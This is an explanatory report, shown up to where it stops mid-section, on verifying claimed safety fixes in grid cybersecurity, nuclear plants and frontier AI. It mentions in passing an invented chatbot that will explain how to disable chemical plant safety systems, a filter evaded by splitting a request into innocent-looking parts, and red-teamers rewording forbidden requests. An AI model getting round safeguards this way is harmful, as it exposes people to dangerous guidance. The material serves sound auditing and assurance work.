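# Independent verification of reported safety fixes in critical infrastructure and frontier AI

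## What a report of a completed fix claims

Independent verification of a safety fix is a check on an organisation's claim that it has solved a security or safety problem, carried out by someone who does not answer to the organisation and gains nothing from a favourable result. Regulators, customers and the public need such checks because they mostly cannot inspect the fixes themselves. For example, a power company's customers cannot see its control room, and people who use an AI model cannot see the filters around it.

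*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, compares seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that a regime needs leadership with the capacity to run it, security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement. Gaps in security were more frequent where one of these was weak. The evidence comes from case studies, interviews and earlier literature, so it cannot show how much verification contributes by itself.

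US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would do debilitating damage to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The definition dates from 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and the government now applies it across 16 sectors, including energy, communications and water. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also lists a "Defense Industrial Base Sector", which covers more than 100,000 companies and their subcontractors according to CISA's *Defense Industrial Base Sector*. A small firm that machines parts for missiles therefore counts as critical infrastructure. In *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, Brown, Brown and White (2026) expect the label to decide which companies must follow federal rules on reporting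 cyber incidents, which are due in final form this autumn. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and the government depends heavily on what they choose to spend and disclose.

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two common ways to decide which models qualify are by performance and by computing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance. It counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, and it also counts a company that substantially extends someone else's frontier model as a developer. California's Senate Bill 53 uses computing power. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and calls the developer "large" if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Brundage and colleagues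 prefer performance because it tracks risk more directly, but a company can calculate computing power before training begins.

### From discovery to closure

A mitigation is any measure that reduces a known risk, whether or not it removes the cause. A fix, or remediation, is narrower because it aims to remove a specific problem that somebody has found. If the lock on a gate is broken, posting a guard is a mitigation and mending the lock is a fix. For AI models, people usually call mitigations safeguards, which include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, and cutting it off from the internet.

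First, an inspector, an employee, an attacker or someone else finds a problem. The organisation then makes a plan with dates for fixing it. In US federal practice this is the "plan of action and milestones", which appears in the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Engineers install the fix, and the organisation issues a completion report stating that the promised fix is in place. Someone checks that statement, ideally with a retest, which repeats the test that revealed the problem. The final step is closure, the decision to record the problem as solved and stop tracking it.

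*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), NIST's procedures for organisations outside government that hold sensitive government information, lists confirming that known weaknesses "have been addressed" among the uses of a security assessment. But an organisation can also skip this check and close the problem based on its own completion report. Nobody then tracks the problem, and a mistake may stay in place until the next test or attack. A completion report can be false because of deceit, error, or a fix that does not work.

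### Five different claims

An organisation that reports a completed fix may be claiming that it has designed a suitable measure, that it has installed the measure, that the measure operates everywhere it should, that the measure stops the harm, or that it will continue to stop it. Each claim needs different evidence, and two invented examples show how much the claims can differ.

The first invented case is an electricity utility with forty substations. Its technicians can log in from home to the computers that work the switches, and a security test shows that anyone on the internet can reach the same login page and try passwords. The utility decides to block the page from the open internet and admit technicians only through a gateway that requires a one-time code. The second is an AI company whose chatbot will explain how to disable a chemical plant's safety systems. The company decides to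 add a filter, a smaller model that reads each request and draft answer and blocks any of this kind.

Auditors call a measure that prevents or detects trouble a control. Under *AS 2201*, an auditing standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a control's design is effective if the control would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. An auditor can usually determine this by asking questions, watching the work and reading documents. The utility's design fails if its plan omits a supplier's maintenance line that leads to the same computers. The AI company's design fails if its description of the forbidden request covers a question asked whole but not the same question split into innocent-looking parts.

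The claim that a fix has been installed is a factual claim about equipment and software, and it is comparatively easy to check. At the utility, an assessor can read the setting off the firewall, the device that controls which connections get through. At the AI company, the assessor needs to see that the filter is switched on in the live product, not just in a test copy. Installation is also the claim an engineer can honestly make on the day the work ends.

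Coverage is harder to verify because it depends on a complete list of the systems that need the fix. Suppose the utility has changed the setting at all forty substations in its inventory but bought a forty-first last year and never added it. Every record would be correct, but the login page at the forty-first would still be open. Similarly, the AI company may have added its filter to its website but forgotten the phone app, an older version of the model that it still sells, or the interface that other firms' software uses to send requests. NIST's lowest grade of assessment coverage, "basic", uses a representative sample of the items in question. If that sample comes from the organisation's own list, it can show that the entries are accurate but can't reveal a substation missing from the list.

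Someone has to try to cause the harm, or a safe imitation of it, to find out whether the measure stops it. At the utility, testers try to reach the login page from outside, then look for other routes to the same computers. A demanding version is the threat-led penetration test, an authorised simulated attack on live systems that is modelled on the methods of real attackers. At the AI company, testers reword the forbidden request in every way they can think of. The utility's test shows whether an outsider can reach the login page at a given moment, while the AI company's test gives the rate at which the filter blocks requests. If the filter blocks 990 of 1,000 attempts, whether that amounts to a fix depends on how much damage the other ten answers could do and how hard the testers tried.

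A test on a single day cannot establish durability, the claim that a fix will last. A technician at the utility might reopen the login page during a storm to work from home, then forget to close it. The AI company might replace its model with one whose answers the old filter classifies less accurately. The PCAOB requires a new control to be in effect long enough for the auditor to test it before relying on it, and treats testing over a longer period as better evidence. The time scale is shorter for AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

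This five-way division of the claim is finer than the official schemes. Under NIST's framework, assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome", and PCAOB separates only the design of a control from its operation. The finer division is useful because evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Forty firewall records support the claim that firewalls were installed at forty sites, but they don't show whether an attacker can still get in. If a break-in fails at one site, that is evidence that the measure works there, but not at the other thirty-nine.

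### Who checks, and by what means

NIST classifies checks by who performs them. The first party is the supplier or manufacturer, the second party is the purchaser or user, and a third party is distinct from both and has no interest in their dealings. NIST treats government separately because of its regulatory role. A self-assessment, in which an organisation scores or judges how far it meets a set of requirements, is a first-party check. A defence ministry's inspection of a contractor it buys from is a second-party check, and a test by a laboratory with no ties to either side is a third-party check. A regulator's inspection is a government check, but the regulator, like a customer, has a stake in the outcome and the power to demand access. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, considers third-party testing appropriate where, among other things, the risks of non-compliance are high.

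Brundage and colleagues point out that a company's statements about its AI systems may draw on deep inside knowledge but lack the credibility of a disinterested source. Outside assessors have that credibility but often lack inside access. One response is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. This is an old problem in the field. When OpenAI introduced an early report on how outsiders might verify AI developers' claims, it listed ten possible mechanisms, with third-party auditing first. Brundage and colleagues now propose four levels of assurance for such audits, so that readers can tell how much the auditor had to take on trust.

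Ross and Pillitteri distinguish three methods an assessor can use. The assessor can examine things such as policies, settings and logs, interview the people involved, or test a mechanism or activity by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. One of their examples is a rule that only certain staff may hold powerful administrator accounts. An assessor can examine the list of such accounts, interview the system administrators, or test the mechanism that enforces the limit.

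PCAOB ranks methods of testing a control by the strength of evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking questions, watching the work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. The ranking is a professional rule and PCAOB cites no experiment for it, but the reasoning seems sound, because a test examines the system itself rather than a document that may be wrong about it. NIST (2021) stated more bluntly in a draft of its assessment guidance that control assessments are not about checklists or "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits".

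Records are often the only affordable evidence that a fix covers every site and has lasted. A test shows what happened at one place on one day, while a year of firewall logs can show when someone reopened the login page and for how long. Tests are suited to checking whether the fix stops the harm.

Any party can use any method to check a fix, so the words "independently verified" are less informative than they seem. A utility's own staff may make a serious attempt to break into its login page, while an outside auditor may only read the change records. Anyone relying on the result needs to know who checked the fix and what they did.

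### Two ways for a check to go wrong

If a checker passes a bad fix, the danger remains and, worse, people stop tracking it. Failing a good fix wastes money and time, and an engineer who has to redo sound work will think less of the next assessor.

A hypothetical example shows how much the method of checking matters. Suppose organisations report 100 fixes, of which 20 do not work. An assessor who tests the systems catches 18 of the 20 bad fixes and wrongly fails 4 of the 80 good ones. Of the 78 fixes that pass, 2 are bad, or about 3%. Another assessor, who reads only the records, catches 6 of the 20 bad fixes and also wrongly fails 4 good ones. Of the 90 fixes that pass, 14 are bad, or about 16%. Without any check, 20% would have been bad, so reviewing the records lowered the share only slightly, even though all 90 fixes now carry a pass.

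A stricter assessor with the same evidence will pass fewer bad fixes but fail more good ones. Only better evidence reduces both errors. PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. One successful login by a stranger proves that the utility's fix has failed, but a hundred unsuccessful attempts do not prove that the next one will fail. However, PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation. An AI filter will never block everything, so most of the disagreement about whether a fix to it worked will be over how many failures to allow.

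A failed check can also mean that the assessor could not find out whether the fix worked. Ross and Pillitteri's scheme allows only two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", and assessors use the second both for possible defects and for cases where they could not get enough information. A count of failures may therefore include working fixes that nobody could verify.

### Why organisations report early

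An organisation can report a fix too soon without being dishonest. Everyone can see a missed deadline, but nobody notices a premature completion report unless somebody checks. People may also mean different things by "done". The engineer means that the setting is in place, the manager passes this on as "fixed", and the regulator takes it to mean that the harm can no longer happen.

Cost and competition also give organizations reasons to cut checking short. The Congressional Research Service observes that owners of vulnerable infrastructure may face significant up-front costs to improve security, and each further week of checking adds to those costs. Mitch and colleagues name competitive pressure as one reason to doubt that AI developers can regulate themselves. Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressure leads companies to push their safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or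 give "premature sign-off" so that a release can go ahead on time. They add that close-knit teams tend to suppress their doubts. This argument rests mainly on incentives and doesn't establish how often such pressure actually compromises the checking.

Both invented organisations could end up in this position. The utility has finished 38 substations and scheduled the last two for Monday, but its regulator wants an answer by Friday, so the project manager reports the work as complete. The day before a launch, the AI company's filter blocks every request in the company's own test set, and the team sees no reason to write more requests.

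## How reports of completed fixes turn out to be false

A false completion report need not be a lie, as with the project manager who counted two unfinished substations as done. Real cases have four main causes. Someone may lie, or may close the record without checking the work. Engineers may install a fix that leaves the cause of the problem in place. Or a later change may undo a working fix, so a report that was true when written is false by the time anyone relies on it.

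Each cause of a false report calls for a different check. An auditor can catch a lie by comparing what managers wrote with what their engineers recorded at the time, but that comparison won't reveal a faulty software patch that everyone involved believes works. The causes also overlap, and one nuclear plant in Ohio provides examples of several.

### Deliberate falsehood

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power is the largest city-owned electricity utility in the United States. Like other operators on the high-voltage grid, it must follow the reliability rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and give regional auditors the information they need to check its compliance. Its regional body, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, audited the utility in 2020.

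In October 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a settlement of its investigation into whether the utility had intentionally given those auditors false, inaccurate or misleading information. The utility agreed to pay $350,000 and to file annual compliance reports for two years, or three if FERC's enforcement staff want another. It accepted the settlement's statement of facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

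The utility gave its auditors false answers, mostly by leaving things out. *FERC Fines Electric Utility for Providing False Information to NERC Regional Entity*, a client note from the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the utility omitted relevant material when it answered the auditors' requests for data. The staff who prepared the answers, some of them senior, knew about the material and falsely told the auditors that they could not find it. An outside consultant hired to help with the audit warned that leaving the material out could look like hiding information, but the consultant and the utility then finalised the answers without it.

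Another law firm's account, Morgan Lewis' *LADWP's $350,000 Warning*, identifies the hidden subject as a 2018 "Testing Event" involving cyber assets, the computer equipment that the grid's security rules cover. So the utility's false statement was about whether evidence existed, not whether it had completed a particular repair. It still matters for reports of fixes, because auditors usually depend on the operator for records of whether a protection worked in the past. If the operator says it cannot locate a document, the auditor cannot easily tell concealment from bad filing.

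The utility reported its own conduct to the regional body in June 2023, about three years after the audit. Baker Botts calls the fine a rare penalty for inaccurate information in a NERC audit, and it is the only such penalty among the eleven settlements on FERC's list for 2025. These penalties could be rare because utilities seldom deceive their auditors or because auditors seldom detect the deception.

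More is known about the Davis-Besse nuclear power station on Lake Erie, whose operator, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), admitted the facts in detail. The problem was in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Sixty-nine nozzles pass through the lid so that machinery above can raise and lower the control rods. The water inside is at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit and 2,000 pounds per square inch, and it contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction. If a nozzle cracks, water can escape, leave acid deposits on the lid and corrode the steel. A crack that runs around a nozzle can also grow until the nozzle breaks off. The pressure could then eject the nozzle, and the reactor would lose coolant through the hole.

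In August 2001, after several plants had found cracks of this kind, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators what they had done to detect them and when they would next inspect. Any plant that did not plan to inspect by 31 December had to explain why it was safe to keep running. FENOC had scheduled its next refuelling for late March 2002. Its staff estimated that a combined inspection and refuelling starting in January would take 45 days instead of 34 and require the company to spend more on replacement electricity.

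FENOC therefore argued, in five letters over three months, that the plant could safely wait. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) sets four false statements in these letters against what the company's employees knew:

| What FENOC told the NRC in 2001 | What its employees knew |
|---|---|
| Staff inspected the lid in accordance with the plant's boric acid procedure. | An engineer who inspected the lid in 1996 had noted that the procedure's steps "cannot be fully implemented". |
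| Staff inspected the entire lid in 1996. | The same engineer's videotape showed that the position and size of the inspection ports made this impossible. |
| Staff cleaned the lid in spring 2000, which would allow a good inspection in April 2002. | The engineer who inspected it in 2000 knew that substantial deposits remained. |
| Staff inspected every nozzle in 1996 except four in the centre. | The 1996 videotape contradicted this too. |

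The last statement was the most misleading because the company used it to estimate the risk of damage to the reactor core. The estimate, included in the same letter, purported to show that the risk was low enough to make an immediate inspection unnecessary. It assumed that the 1996 inspection had been as complete as the letter claimed, and the engineer who had carried out that inspection assured the estimate's author that it had been. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would not have discovered that this assumption was false.

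The plant ran until 16 February 2002, about seven weeks past the NRC's date. In March, workers found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid (Department of Justice, *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*, 2006). Later analysis traced it to corrosive coolant leaking through a cracked nozzle. In its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), the NRC concluded that the damage had taken years to develop and that the agency would have acted immediately to shut the plant had it known about the leak.

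FENOC's own files already held evidence that contradicted its letters. The company had the 1996 videotape, and in September 2001 some employees had received a consultant's letter describing substantial deposits on the centre of the lid. An outsider with the right to see the original recordings could probably have exposed the false statements that autumn, but someone who read only FENOC's letters would have found a consistent and technically competent argument.

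The NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine, at the time the largest single fine it had ever proposed, according to its *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). Of this, $5 million was for restarting and running the plant with a leak. Only $230,000 was for false or incomplete records and letters, because the law capped the penalty for each violation. FENOC paid the full fine. In January 2006 it also agreed to pay $28 million, including $4.35 million for community projects, in return for deferred criminal prosecution. In that agreement, it admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

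### Records closed without a check

Davis-Besse had a problem with its internal paperwork before anyone wrote to the NRC. Staff recorded defects in "condition reports", which were supposed to stay open until someone had dealt with the defect. By the time the plant restarted in May 2000, FENOC had closed at least three reports about boric acid deposits on the lid and nearby equipment. The NRC found that FENOC had closed them without finding the source of the acid, removing the deposits from the lid, or taking steps to stop them from coming back.

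The NRC judged these closures wilful, but they still show how a defect can disappear from view without being repaired. Instead of cleaning off all the acid, the plant's engineers wrote analyses to justify running the reactor with some of it still there. The company had decided to accept the problem, and a manager who later checked the list of open defects would not have found it. FENOC had also postponed a plant modification it had chosen to remedy earlier failures to follow the boric acid procedure.

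Organizations also mark fixes complete without checking them in cases where nobody alleges deceit. In 2013 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined 19 actions that the US Internal Revenue Service had promised to take in response to audits. All were meant to correct security weaknesses in systems that held taxpayers' data, and the agency had recorded all of them as fully implemented. The inspector general's report, *Improved Controls Are Needed to Ensure That All Planned Corrective Actions for Security Weaknesses Are Fully Implemented*, found that the agency had only partly carried out eight of them, or 42%.

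Nineteen items is a small sample. Even if the inspectors had drawn them at random from a long list of closed items, the true share of unfinished ones could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds. The result is also more than a decade old and comes from a single agency. It still shows that managers' approval is weak evidence that a fix is finished, since managers had signed off all 19.

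Fixes that are only partly carried out may also be reported as complete. An agency that has changed the settings on most of its servers has done real work, and the form usually has no option for partial completion, so the person filling it in may feel entitled to mark the fix as done. Of the five claims in a completion report, the one about design is likely to be right in these cases, while the one about installation or coverage is likely to be wrong. An assessor who asks to see an example of the finished work will therefore be shown a genuine one, which won't reveal the servers that were missed.

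The person who marks a fix as complete is often also responsible for meeting its deadline, and can sign it off without spending the days that checking it may take. One remedy is to have someone else decide whether the fix is complete, provided they inspect the system itself and not just the form.

### Fixes that leave the cause in place

A fix can also fail when everyone has done what they said they did. Suppose the staff at Davis-Besse had scrubbed the lid clean in 2000 and reported it. The report would have been true, but the nozzle would have kept leaking. Recording the cleaning as the repair would have been a mistake, though cleaning was still worth doing because fresh deposits on a clean lid would have pointed to the leak.

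The same thing happens with software. A program might crash, or let an attacker take control, when it receives a file name that is too long. A researcher reports that uploading a file with such a name triggers the flaw. The developer adds a length check to the upload page, repeats the researcher's attack, sees that it fails and publishes a patch. But the program also accepts file names by email, and these reach the same faulty code. The developer has blocked the reported attack without removing the flaw. Publishing the patch may even help attackers by showing them which part of the program to study.

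Software has the best measurements, because open-source projects keep a public history of every change. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) studied more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 security flaws in 682 open-source projects. They estimated that about 7% of security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely and about 5% introduced new problems. Both figures can include only failures that someone has noticed, so 7% is better read as a minimum for incomplete fixes.

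Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, studied "zero-days", flaws that attackers exploit before the developer has a patch for them. Six of the 24 zero-days from 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already known, as were at least nine of the 18 from the first half of 2022. The team argued that more thorough patching could have prevented many of these attacks.

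Project Zero's team counted attacks rather than patches, so the 2022 result does not mean that half of all patches fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers patch 1,000 flaws and 50 of the patches are incomplete. Attackers then exploit 20 new flaws, ten of which are left over from the incomplete patches and are easier to find because the published patches point to them. Half of the exploited flaws would be variants of old ones, although only 5% of the patches were incomplete. Project Zero's numbers are therefore compatible with Li and Paxson's much lower one. Judging by Project Zero's numbers, incomplete fixes probably attract more than their share of attacks.

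A newer figure is much higher. SecureFlag, a company that sells training in secure programming, reported in 2026 that about a quarter of 805,663 fixes attempted in its exercises had failed. The data is the company's own, and it benefits if customers believe that programmers need more training. More importantly, the fixes were made for practice, and a professional team would normally have a colleague review a patch and run tests before releasing it. However, every attempt in the exercises was tested, which often doesn't happen in real work. The figure is reasonable evidence that a programmer's first attempt at a security fix is often wrong, but it is little help in estimating how many released patches are wrong.

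All of these numbers come from software, where a failed fix often leaves a trace in the code and thousands of outsiders look for one. The numbers may not apply to a substation or a defence network. Fixes in closed systems probably get less scrutiny, which could make failures more common and harder to count.

### Fixes that later lapse

In 2013 Apple's engineers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the software that displays pages in its Safari browser. A report that the fix was complete would have been accurate at the time. In 2016 other engineers reorganised that part of the code and brought the flaw back without noticing. It remained for about five years, until attackers were found exploiting it in early 2022. Maddie Stone of Project Zero traced this history in *An Autopsy on a Zombie In-the-Wild 0-day* (2022).

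Checks in 2013 could not have revealed the problem, because it did not exist then. A regression test might have revealed it later. In such a test, programmers keep the old attack, or a harmless version of it, and run it automatically against every new version of the program. This works only if the test covers the way the flaw returns, and reorganising the code can open a route that the old test doesn't cover.

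Physical plants and office routines have no history of changes that a researcher can read line by line, so lapses there are harder to trace. A supplier might restore an old configuration from a backup, for example, and leave no sign of the change. Procedures are especially prone to lapse because people have to carry them out each time. Davis-Besse had a written programme for finding boric acid leaks and treating corrosion, but according to the Department of Justice, staff failed to perform its inspection and cleaning steps properly in 1996, 1998 and 2000. The programme remained in force throughout, so confirming that it existed would not have revealed these failures.

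How often fixes lapse is difficult to measure because someone has to check the same fixes repeatedly over several years, and closing a problem means deciding to stop checking. Even an organisation that closes a problem properly, after a good retest, stops tracking it from then on unless it schedules another check.

### Why nobody knows how common false reports are

These results can't be combined into an overall rate because they measure different things. The inspector general's 42% is a share of the promised fixes that one tax agency had marked as closed, Li and Paxson's 7% is a share of published patches, and SecureFlag's quarter is a share of attempts at exercises. The Los Angeles and Davis-Besse cases prove that such deceit happens and reveal something about how it works, but they have no denominator, so they can't show how often it happens.

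A false report becomes known only if something exposes it, such as a whistleblower, an accident, an auditor who looks in the right place or, occasionally, a confession by the organisation, as with the Los Angeles utility. The number of known cases therefore depends on the share of reports that are false multiplied by the chance that a false one is exposed, and both are unknown. Suppose organisations file 10,000 completion reports and 20 are exposed as false. The same public record would fit very different true rates. If every false report is exposed, the rate is 0.2%. If only one in a hundred is, there were 2,000 false reports and the rate is 20%.

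The chance that a false report will be exposed also depends on why it is false. Attackers and researchers test popular software every day, so an incomplete patch in a web browser has a fair chance of being found. Someone who lies about a fix will usually try to hide the evidence too, and the outsiders who might notice often have no access. At Davis-Besse, the false reports were exposed only because corrosion had made a hole in the reactor lid. If the corrosion had been shallow, the 2002 refuelling might have ended with routine cleaning and no questions about the letters. The causes that appear most often in the public record are therefore not necessarily the most common.

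Even when a report is known to be false, the reason may be uncertain. To show deceit, an investigator has to establish what the report's author knew at the time, which is far harder than showing that the fix is missing. The NRC could do this at Davis-Besse because it had a videotape and an engineer's written note. Without them, the same letters might have passed for careless work. Settlements add to the uncertainty when, as in Los Angeles, the organisation accepts the facts but does not admit to a violation. Counts of proven lies are therefore likely to be too low, with some lies probably counted as honest errors.

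Trends in the number of false reports are also hard to interpret. If a regulator doubles its inspections, it will probably uncover more false reports, and honesty will appear to be declining even if it is improving. When US assessors rescored defence contractors' security self-assessments, for example, they found inflated scores that nobody had been counting before. A regulator that stops inspecting will find fewer false reports, whether or not honesty has improved.

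To find the true rate of false reports in a group of organisations, assessors need to pick completion reports at random, including ones nobody has reason to doubt, and test the actual fixes. This costs far more than investigating complaints, and most of the money goes on confirming fixes that work. Assessors also need a sound way to check each fix. If they would pass a lid because it has been scrubbed, even though the nozzle beneath it still leaks, they will underestimate the rate however carefully they draw the sample.

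## How a single reported fix is confirmed

The North American power grid has a formal procedure for checking each reported fix, and some published cases are detailed enough to show how it works. NERC, the grid's reliability organisation, oversees the rules, and six regional bodies enforce them. The cybersecurity rules are called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and five of them accounted for more than 800 reported violations in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026).

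A case begins when a utility reports its own violation or an auditor finds one. The utility proposes a mitigation plan with dated milestones, carries it out and certifies that it has finished. The regional body then verifies the work and closes the case. Federal staff later review a sample of cases.

### One missing update

Penalty notice NOC-2660, from April 2020, comes with the plans, certifications and verifications for several violations. One violation in NERC's *Record documents for the violations of CIP-007-6 R2* began with a false completion report. Utilities had 35 days after evaluating a security patch to install it or write a plan to manage the risk without it. The utility in this case finished evaluating a batch of patches on 30 March 2017. Its change order, the work ticket for installing them, recorded the job as complete on 28 April.

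On 8 May an employee was updating a different record, the "baseline" of what software each machine runs, and found that some of the updates were missing. The 35-day deadline had passed four days earlier. Technicians installed the updates on 45 pieces of equipment on 25 May, and the utility reported the violation to its regional body, ReliabilityFirst, on 14 June.

The utility caught the error because it kept two records of the same work for different purposes. Utilities' own controls also caught nearly 80% of the violations reported in the first half of 2025, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025). NERC takes a high volume of self-reports as a sign that utilities are good at detecting problems. But when utilities find their own violations, the first step depends on how hard they look and, as the Los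 Angeles case showed, on whether their staff hand over what they find.

The next step is the mitigation plan, which must give the cause of the violation, the corrective action, the action to prevent a recurrence, any risk in the meantime, and a timetable. If the work will take more than three months, the milestones can be no more than three months apart. An authorised representative signs the plan, and the regional body or NERC can reject it.

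Identifying the cause is the hardest part. When the utility's staff first met to discuss it, on 24 May, they blamed an expert who had not installed the updates and a missed warning. The expert should have told a colleague on day 25 that the work was running late, but there was no automatic alarm. At a second meeting, on 5 July, staff found a bigger problem. The utility's procedure called for a rescan of all equipment after each round of patching to confirm that the patches had been installed, but the scanning tool covered only part of the equipment. The utility had no way to check the rest.

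The final plan had five milestones. The utility had already completed the first, installing the missing updates. It also promised to investigate automatic alarms, write a monthly checklist, adapt a script that compares the software on each machine with the patches it should have, and switch on a monitoring feature by 7 December. If the staff had stopped at the May explanation, they might have improved the warnings without noticing the gap in the scanning.

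### What the verifier saw

ReliabilityFirst's verifier worked from documents the utility had assembled to support its certification. For the missing updates, these included the new change order, with its approvals and completion date of 25 May, and a baseline dated 30 May showing the new software version. The documents also included a list of equipment for which the utility had written a risk plan, and the paperwork for retiring one machine.

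The baseline is the strongest of these documents because the same kind of record had exposed the false report. However, the package also showed that the retired machine had left service on 1 December, so ReliabilityFirst must have read the package at least six months after the baseline's date. The baseline was good evidence of what the machines contained five days after the repair, but not of what they contained when ReliabilityFirst checked.

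The evidence for the preventive measures was weaker. The verifier accepted written instructions as proof of both the checklist and the script. The instructions show that somebody wrote a procedure, but not that the script can detect a missing patch. The utility could have tested the script by leaving a harmless update off one test machine and checking whether the script raised an exception.

The notice in NERC's *Record documents for the violation of CIP-003-3 R6* includes other cases in which a utility had not done exactly what it promised. In one, the utility had promised to update a procedure so that a leader would have to approve certain reassignments, but it instead updated a job aid, an instruction sheet for staff. The verifier noted the difference and passed the milestone anyway. This may have been sensible, because staff may well read the sheet more often than the procedure. But the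 verifier confirmed only that the utility had done roughly what it promised, which doesn't establish that the violation won't happen again.

Checking by milestones makes verification manageable because each promise has a date and a document. But it only confirms that the plan was carried out. If the plan addresses the wrong cause, the verifier will confirm the milestones and close the case while the real cause remains.

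### What outsiders cannot check

Before publishing the documents, NERC removed the names of the utility and software products, the share of equipment that the scanning tool could reach, and the dates of the certification and verification in the patching case. It also removed the number of affected machines almost everywhere, but 45 still appears in one line of a timeline. In another case, the evidence for a milestone was a signed attestation, and NERC removed the description of what the signatory had attested.

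There are good reasons to withhold some of this information. A list of unpatched equipment with product names would help an attacker. But an outsider cannot tell whether the scanning tool missed a twentieth of the equipment or half, which greatly affects how serious the violation was. Nor can an outsider look up the same utility's record elsewhere, or read the baseline and judge whether the verifier was right to accept it. An outsider can follow the verifier's reasoning from the published papers but cannot repeat the check.

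Anyone without access therefore has to rely on those who review the regional bodies' work. NERC and FERC, the federal energy regulator, jointly examine a sample of cases each year from two streamlined programmes. Under NERC's Rules of Procedure, in the version effective from May 2025, these are "compliance exceptions", for violations that pose minimal risk, and "Find, Fix, Track and Report", for those that pose minimal or moderate risk. More serious cases follow other routes, such as the full penalty notice.

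The 2025 review covered cases that NERC had posted between October 2023 and September 2024. NERC reported in August 2025 that it had requested evidence from the regional bodies in late 2024 and evaluated it in the first half of 2025. FERC issued its notice in September, and the reviewers found no significant problems, according to PRIA's *FERC Approves NERC's Electric Grid Enforcement Programs Review* (2025), a summary by a policy-tracking service. RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025) also reports no issues. The samples are small. For the previous year's review, FERC staff looked at 32 of 173 cases in one programme and 30 of 889 in the other, according to FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Notice of Staff Review of Enforcement Programs* (2024).

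This is decent evidence that the regional bodies handle low-risk cases as FERC expects, but much weaker evidence that the fixes work. The regional bodies supplied the files for the review, and where they had verified a fix as ReliabilityFirst did, those files were based on documents from the utilities. If a utility's baseline leaves out a machine, every later reviewer will read the same incomplete baseline.

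FERC staff also audit some utilities themselves. In fiscal year 2025, they found that most of the utilities' security processes met the CIP requirements but that some potential violations and security risks remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. These audits are not public either. How cases are closed may get more attention soon, because in early 2025 NERC began reviewing whether the six regional bodies follow consistent procedures for closing them.

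NERC also tracks how quickly utilities fix violations. Of the mitigations they completed over five years, utilities finished about 80% within six months of reporting the violation. That figure excludes unfinished mitigations, which are likely to include the slowest, and it doesn't measure whether the fixes worked.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The verifier in these cases accepted signed statements, written procedures, emails, screenshots and configuration records. The table ranks these kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest and adds two that require the assessor to interact directly with the system. The ranking extends the PCAOB's, and both are based on reasoning rather than experiments.

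| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | A named person takes responsibility for the claim. | Anything the signatory does not know or hides. |
| Policy document | The organisation has designed a measure. | Whether anyone follows it. |
| Screenshot | One machine had a certain setting at one moment. | Other machines, later changes and edits to the image. |
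| Configuration export | Many machines had the right settings on one date. | Machines outside the export, and whether the settings stop the harm. |
| Observation on site | The equipment and the staff's routine are as described. | Faults that nobody can see, and what staff do when no assessor is present. |
| Retest | The original route to the harm is closed. | Routes and machines that nobody tested. |

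The order can change with the claim, since settings exported from every site are better evidence of coverage than a retest at one site. An assessor who can do both should use the export to choose where to test, then visit one or two sites to look for equipment missing from the export.

Evidence is also stronger when the assessor collects it. In one of the access cases in NOC-2660, the proof that the utility had removed some users' access was an email from its own expert with screenshots attached. The expert was probably honest, but chose which screens to capture. If the assessor asks the expert to share a screen and then picks which accounts to open, the evidence is almost the same but much harder to arrange in advance, and collecting it takes little extra effort.

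A signed statement adds little to an assessor's knowledge of the system, but it records who claimed what and when, which an investigator will need if the claim turns out to be false.

### How to retest a fix

In another violation from the same notice, the utility recorded a problem as fixed months before it was. In early 2017 a quarterly review identified people who no longer needed access to a shared drive with sensitive information about the grid's computers. Their supervisors asked for the access to be removed, and the ticketing system recorded the requests as complete. At the end of September another review found that six of these people could still open the drive. The utility concluded that a supervisor could close a ticket without any evidence that the access was gone.

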